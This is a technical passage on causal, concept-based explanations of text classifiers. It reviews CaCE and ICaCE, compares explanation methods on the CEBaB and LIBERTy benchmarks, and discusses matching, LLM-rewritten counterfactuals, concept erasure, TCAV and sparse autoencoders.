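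A user who doesn't suspect any particular feature can still test the classifier on material from elsewhere. Networks trained on images from RVL-CDIP lost at least 14 points on documents from other sources, while models that use text lost 3 or 4. Such a drop is a sign that a network depends on something peculiar to its training collection, but it doesn't show what that is. The user could look for candidates by covering one region at a time on many pages, then show them to somebody who knows where the pages came from.

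According to Larson and Leach, Saifullah and colleagues had already noticed that the codes were often highly relevant in explanations of document classifiers, but didn't investigate further. Telnoff and colleagues add that standard LIME had failed to reveal the codes in that earlier work. Other explanation methods had identified them, but only later experiments that removed the codes measured how much accuracy depended on them.

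## Concepts as variables

Concepts, such as how urgent a document is or how ill a patient seems, are properties of the whole text rather than of any single part. For example, a job application can convey long experience through dates, job titles and a confident tone without using the word "experience".

As with sarcasm, deleting words can't set a concept to a chosen value. To find out how a classifier responds to good service, one needs a counterfactual text in which the service is good and everything that doesn't depend on the service stays the same.

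### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept over a whole population of inputs. They worked with images, but the definition also applies to texts. If a concept C changes from the value c to the value c′,

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ].

X is an input drawn from the process that produces the texts or pictures, and E is the average over that process. Judea Pearl's notation do(C = c′) means setting the concept to c′ regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. This differs from selecting the inputs that happen to have the value c′.

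One of their experiments shows why the difference matters. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network learned to ignore colour anyway. Recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. If half the bars are vertical and the network outputs 1 for those and 0 for the rest, its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. Comparing only these averages would give an effect of 0.8.

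Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, use the corresponding effect for a single text, the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), u ] − f(x).

Here u stands for the circumstances that led to the text x, such as one particular dinner. Nobody can repeat the dinner with worse food, so in practice one estimates the effect as f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is a counterfactual text.

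One of their illustrative reviews is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," and the version with bad food is "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier gives the first a 0.80 probability of being favourable and the second 0.35. The ICaCE of changing the food from good to bad is 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45. If the same change has effects of −0.20 and −0.10 on two other reviews, the average of the three effects is −0.25, which is a rough estimate of the CaCE. A weight on the word "excellent" wouldn't measure this effect, because "excellent" praises both the lobster and the decor in the original review.

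### Ways to estimate the effect

Four families of methods estimate these effects, and only two of them are model-agnostic:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual texts | A person or a language model rewrites the text | Outputs |
| Matching | A program finds an existing text that has the new value and is otherwise similar | Outputs |
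| Concept erasure | A program removes the concept from the network's internal representation | Internal activations |
| Concept attribution | A program finds a direction in the activations that stands for the concept | Internal activations |

Abraham and colleagues call every method they test model-agnostic because each keeps the explanation separate from the model. The methods in the last two rows aren't model-agnostic in the usual, stricter sense.

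People can write counterfactual texts well but slowly. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model write them instead. The prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to hold fixed, which are concepts that influence both the changed concept and the text. It can also list mediators, which are concepts through which the changed concept affects the text. Mediators may change if the user wants the total effect, but should stay fixed for only the direct effect.

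Matching uses an existing text instead of generating a new one. For the lobster review, a program would look for a real review with bad food, good decor and bad service, and subtract the classifier's output for the original from its output for the match. According to Gat and colleagues, matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text. They also found that averaging over several matches or several rewritten texts improved every method they tested. Matching needs a collection of texts with known or predicted concept values.

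Erasure methods remove a concept from the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text. INLP, for example, repeatedly trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept from these numbers and removes whatever that classifier relied on. The resulting change in the network's output is the concept's estimated effect. This suits a change from "headache" to "no headache", but not a change from one job to another, because erasing the first job doesn't supply the second.

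Concept attribution started with TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). TCAV takes examples with and without a concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates them, and measures how the output changes with a small step in that direction. ConceptSHAP divides credit among several concepts using Shapley values. In the experiment with coloured bars, TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, although the network ignored colour. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the strong correlation between colour and class caused this error.

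### CEBaB and its simple baseline

CEBaB made it possible to compare such methods on real reviews. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and paid online workers to edit them, changing the opinion of the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise to positive, negative or unknown. The result was 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the four concepts in each text, and five people rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the concept had its intended new value.

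The researchers trained BERT to predict the stars and calculated the ICaCE for each pair of texts. They then compared these effects with the estimates of each explanation method, which had not seen the edited texts. An effect here is a list of five numbers, the changes in the probabilities of the five star ratings. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the true and estimated effects, norm difference compares only their size, and L2 distance reflects both. Lower is better for all three:

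| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on predicted concepts (baseline) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference between groups | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random effects | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
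| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels. It is a surrogate model with concepts as its inputs, so it needs no access to the network's internals. CausaLM retrains the language model to forget a concept. The baseline only picks a random review with the right predicted labels, yet it had the best average. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods.

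The comparison is not quite fair to the methods near the bottom, as Abraham and colleagues partly acknowledge. The baseline and S-Learner receive the concept's new value and the predicted values of the other concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP receive neither and so produce the same result whether the food becomes good or the review stops mentioning it. Some of their error therefore comes from missing information, and a user who knows the new value has no reason to withhold it.

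The human edits are imperfect too. When two workers edited the same review with the same goal, the ratings of their versions were usually within one star of each other but often not identical. Some edits also change far more than one concept. One CEBaB example pairs "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" with "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The labels record only a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, but the rating rises from one star to five because the whole opinion has reversed.

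Later methods have used the edits themselves. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses both the human edits and existing reviews that have the desired combination of concepts. Gat and colleagues describe this approach as training a second network to imitate how the classifier responds to counterfactual texts. They consider it effective but object that every classifier needs its own second network.

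### LIBERTy

CEBaB covers only short restaurant reviews with four concepts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, built a benchmark with longer texts and concepts that influence one another. It has three collections:

- In interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer, the classifier predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The seven concepts include gender, department and seniority.
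- In posts to a medical forum, the classifier chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The concepts are seven symptoms.
- In personal statements by job applicants (the "CV screening" task), the classifier chooses one of three grades. The eight concepts include race, education and work experience.

The texts average between 311 and 351 words, and the test sets contain 3,247 pairs of texts in total.

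A structural causal model generates each collection. This is a set of equations, one for each concept, that calculate the concept's value from its causes and some random noise. The procedure for making a pair of texts is as follows:

1. Draw the noise and calculate all the concepts. Choose a template, which fixes the structure of the text, and a persona, which supplies details such as hobbies.
2. Have GPT-4o write the text from these materials, with its settings chosen to avoid randomness.
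3. Set one concept to a new value, and keep the noise, the template and the persona.
4. Recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In the nurse interviews, the department has a number from 0 to 3, which the model calculates by rounding

0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

and limiting the result to that range. The paper's example is James, an African American man who works in psychiatry (department 2). Men have the value 1 for gender, and African Americans have the value 0 for race. If the noise was 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing the gender to female makes the sum 1.2, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. The counterfactual nurse is therefore a woman in intensive care.

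Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on 1,500 texts from each collection, and only prompted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to classify texts. They used two measures.

The error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances. For the lobster review, the true effect on the probabilities of "favourable" and "unfavourable" is (−0.45, +0.45). An estimate of (−0.30, +0.30) has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0. The L2 distance and the norm difference are both 0.21, so the error distance is 0.14.

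Order-faithfulness is the share of pairs of changes whose effects an explanation puts in the right order. Suppose making the waiter friendly raises the probability of "favourable" by 0.15, while making the food bad lowers it by 0.45. An explanation that estimates −0.40 for the waiter and −0.30 for the food has the order wrong. Random guesses should be right about half the time.

These are the results for single texts, averaged over the five models. The first four columns of numbers give order-faithfulness, where higher is better, and the last gives the error distance, where lower is better.

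| Method | Nurse interviews | Forum posts | Personal statements | Average | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
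| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Texts rewritten by a language model | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | – | 0.46 | – | 0.46 | 0.65 |

LEACE, a newer erasure method, needs internal activations, so it could run only on the three trained models. It also needs a concept that can be absent, which limited it to the forum posts. The best method compares texts by their embeddings in a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label and picks the three most similar texts that have the new concept value.

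When the explained model is also a DeBERTa network trained on the same task, this winning method has an order-faithfulness of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for general sentence embeddings. The gap is much smaller for GPT-4o (0.70 and 0.67) and for Llama (0.58 and 0.57, by my calculation from the full results). Training a network for matching is therefore likely to bring little benefit when explaining a large language model.

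Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their average effect over a whole collection. The task-trained matching method again did best, averaging 0.84 over the three collections, and rewritten texts reached 0.62. ConceptSHAP, tested only on the three trained models, scored 0.41, which is worse than random rankings would score on average.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Gat and colleagues found that texts rewritten by a language model gave better explanations than matching on CEBaB. On LIBERTy, the rewritten texts gave clearly worse explanations than matching. Toker and colleagues think the results differ because CEBaB's reference texts are themselves edits. People and language models both change as few words as they can, so a language model's edit resembles the human reference whether or not it captures the causal effect.

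The choice of prompt may also have contributed to the rewritten texts' poor results. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the personal statements. In their table, the prompt that names all the concepts and allows linked ones to change had an order-faithfulness of 0.58, while the one listing both mediators and confounders had 0.54. Yet they write that the latter worked best, and they used it for the main results. A better prompt would have helped somewhat, but even the weakest matching method scored about 0.65 for the same three models.

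Another odd result is the score of 0.10 for rewritten texts when the explained model was Llama and the texts were forum posts, which is far worse than guessing. If many rewrites left Llama's output exactly the same, the estimated effects would be tied at zero, and a tie would count as a wrong order whenever the true effects differ. Toker and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's workers kept everything else the same, so its reference is roughly the direct effect of a concept. In LIBERTy, changing James's gender also changes his department, and the reference includes the effect of both. A language model that edits the interview has to guess what else would have changed, without access to the equations. But matching on predicted concept values also keeps the other concepts the same, and it did much better than rewriting, so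 the difference in definition can't be the whole explanation.

Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, whereas methods that use only observed data can fail to be. The first result assumes that the approximate texts produce the right output on average. LIBERTy's results suggest that texts rewritten by a language model often don't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee order-faithful explanations for a user who simply prompts a model for counterfactuals.

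### How far to trust synthetic texts

LIBERTy's causal models are artificial. Giving race a number from 0 to 3 and multiplying it by 0.4 does not realistically explain how nurses come to work in a department. Toker and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter, because a faithful explanation has to match the classifier, however the texts were produced. They are right about checking one effect on one classifier, but there are reasons to doubt that the ranking of methods would be the same on real documents.

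Matching benefits from 500 further texts produced by exactly the same process, including the same kinds of template. A hospital or an employer may have no such collection of texts with known concept values. The benchmark also supplies every concept that the equations use, but a real user could never be sure of having them all.

The concepts in the nurse interviews are also unusually explicit. The personnel officer asks James for his gender, and he answers that he is male. One sentence contains the concept, so it is practically a unit. In a real letter, the reader might have to infer gender from a first name or a club membership, and a program that predicts concept values would make more mistakes.

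The reference texts can also differ in more than the concepts. GPT-4o wrote the whole interview again for James's counterfactual, so the text contains no name and opens the conversation with a different remark. Toker and colleagues can still call the text exact, since their process would have produced it in those circumstances. But the new wording could account for part of a change in the classifier's output, and most users wouldn't regard that part as an effect of gender.

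Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts. They found that, on average, 94.2% of the intended concept values were stated or could be inferred. For the personal statements, the figure was only 84.7%. They rated the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as versions of the originals. These are good results for synthetic text, but they only measure how the texts read, so they can't show that the methods would rank the same way on human writing.

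The evidence that GPT-4o is specifically insensitive to demographic concepts is mixed. Toker and colleagues report that it responds weakly to these concepts, and suggest that its developers trained it to do so. They measured sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. In the personal statements, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.21 to gender and 0.42 to race, but it was also only 0.23 to certificates and 0.25 to volunteering. In the nurse interviews, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above the 0.48 in the causal model. Llama responded weakly to all seven concepts in those interviews, including department.

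### Missing concepts, side effects and causes

All these methods require someone to supply the concepts first, and experts' lists tend to leave out shortcuts. Suppose a hiring classifier prefers British spelling, and applicants with more education use it more often. If the list contains education but not spelling, matching may attribute the effect of spelling to education, because the texts it selects for higher education also contain more British spelling. Using a language model to rewrite the text could avoid this if the model kept the original spelling, but the explanation still wouldn't mention spelling.

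Edits can change more than the user intended, as in the Shorebreak reviews. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) addresses this by checking every edit twice. In one example, an edit meant to change the taste produces a sentence about eating a "bright orange, firm papaya". A language model checks that the taste now has its new value and that the other concept on the list hasn't changed by accident. This should catch many bad edits, but it can't detect a change in a property that isn't on the list, such as length or formality. One could roughly estimate the size of such changes by having the same language model reword the text without changing any concept. If the classifier's output moves by 0.2 on average after rewording alone, a concept effect of 0.2 is weak evidence that the concept matters.

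Deciding what an effect should include is harder when concepts cause one another. A classifier might ignore gender and respond only to the nurse's department. Changing James's gender would still change its output in LIBERTy, because the department changes too. This total effect shows whether men and women end up with different predictions. Finding out whether the classifier itself uses gender requires the direct effect, with the department held fixed, which here would be zero. Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the data and being true to the model therefore applies to concepts too, and a report of a concept's effect should specify which concepts were free to change.

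Goyal and colleagues point out that their definition assumes each concept can vary while the others stay the same, which fails if some concepts exclude one another. For example, a forum post can't come from a patient who has both no symptoms and a high fever.

The user also needs to know the causal relations to choose what to keep fixed. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* tries to infer them from the concept values and predicted labels of the accepted texts. These relations would describe the texts the language model produced and may differ from the causal relations in the world.

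### Concepts found by algorithm

A program can look for concepts by clustering, which might remove the need for a list. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues cut pictures of one class into patches, grouped the patches that produced similar activations in the network, and scored each group with TCAV. For a text classifier, one could group words or sentences by the classifier's internal representations of them.

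This requires access to the network, and someone still has to inspect and name each group. A group can also reflect something the network represents but doesn't use in its prediction, a distinction Gat and colleagues stress. Someone without access could cluster texts using another network's embeddings, but the groups would then reflect how that other network represents the texts.

Another approach is to learn a disentangled representation, a short list of numbers that each control one meaningful property of the input. The method of de Mijolla and colleagues can use properties learned this way. A disentangled representation would also be convenient for making counterfactuals, because one could change a single number and generate a new input.

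In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone can't identify such a representation. A small example shows the problem. Let z₁ be the quality of a restaurant's food and z₂ the quality of its service, and suppose that they are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

u₁ and u₂ are also independent, and both follow the same bell curve. u₁ measures general quality, and u₂ measures how much better the food is than the service. A program can generate the same reviews from u₁ and u₂ as from z₁ and z₂, with the same frequencies, so unlabelled reviews cannot show which pair is right, however many there are.

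Locatello and colleagues proved that independent variables can always be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. A program can therefore disentangle the intended properties only if the user supplies further assumptions or some labels. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images, and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

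Sparse autoencoders have become a popular way to find concepts inside language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n,

where b is a constant, the d's are directions that it has learned, and only a few of the a's differ from zero for any one input. Researchers look at the texts for which an aᵢ is large and try to name what they have in common. Since the list can contain many thousands of directions, it may include concepts that no expert would have proposed.

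But the list of directions depends on the autoencoder's size and its random start. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes and found that small ones missed information that larger ones captured. Directions in the larger ones could still be broken down. One that stood for Einstein had parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data and the same language model, changing only the random start. For a large autoencoder trained on a version of Llama 3, different runs shared only about 30% of their directions.

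A set of concepts doesn't have to be unique to be useful. A newsgroup user who learns that a classifier relies on a header line doesn't need to know whether another analysis would treat that line as two concepts. But if the set isn't unique, the absence of a concept doesn't show that the network ignores it, and the number of concepts can't be assumed to be a fact about the network. Each concept found this way is best treated as a hypothesis, which the user can test by writing counterfactual texts and querying the classifier.

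Sparse autoencoders need the network's activations, so someone who can only query the classifier has to look for concepts in its inputs and outputs. Liu, Yu and Zhang's approach, which has a language model propose concepts for a text, needs no activations. Nor does the search in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, where a language model is given texts with their predicted labels and proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes. Using the predictions instead of the correct labels is sensible because it directs the search towards what the classifier does.

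The search then keeps a concept only if it is relevant and helps to distinguish the classes in a large enough share of the examples, which is one half when there are two classes. This produces a short list of broad concepts, but it could easily discard a shortcut. The word "Posting" was in only 22% of the newsgroup messages, so the search would probably drop a concept based on it.
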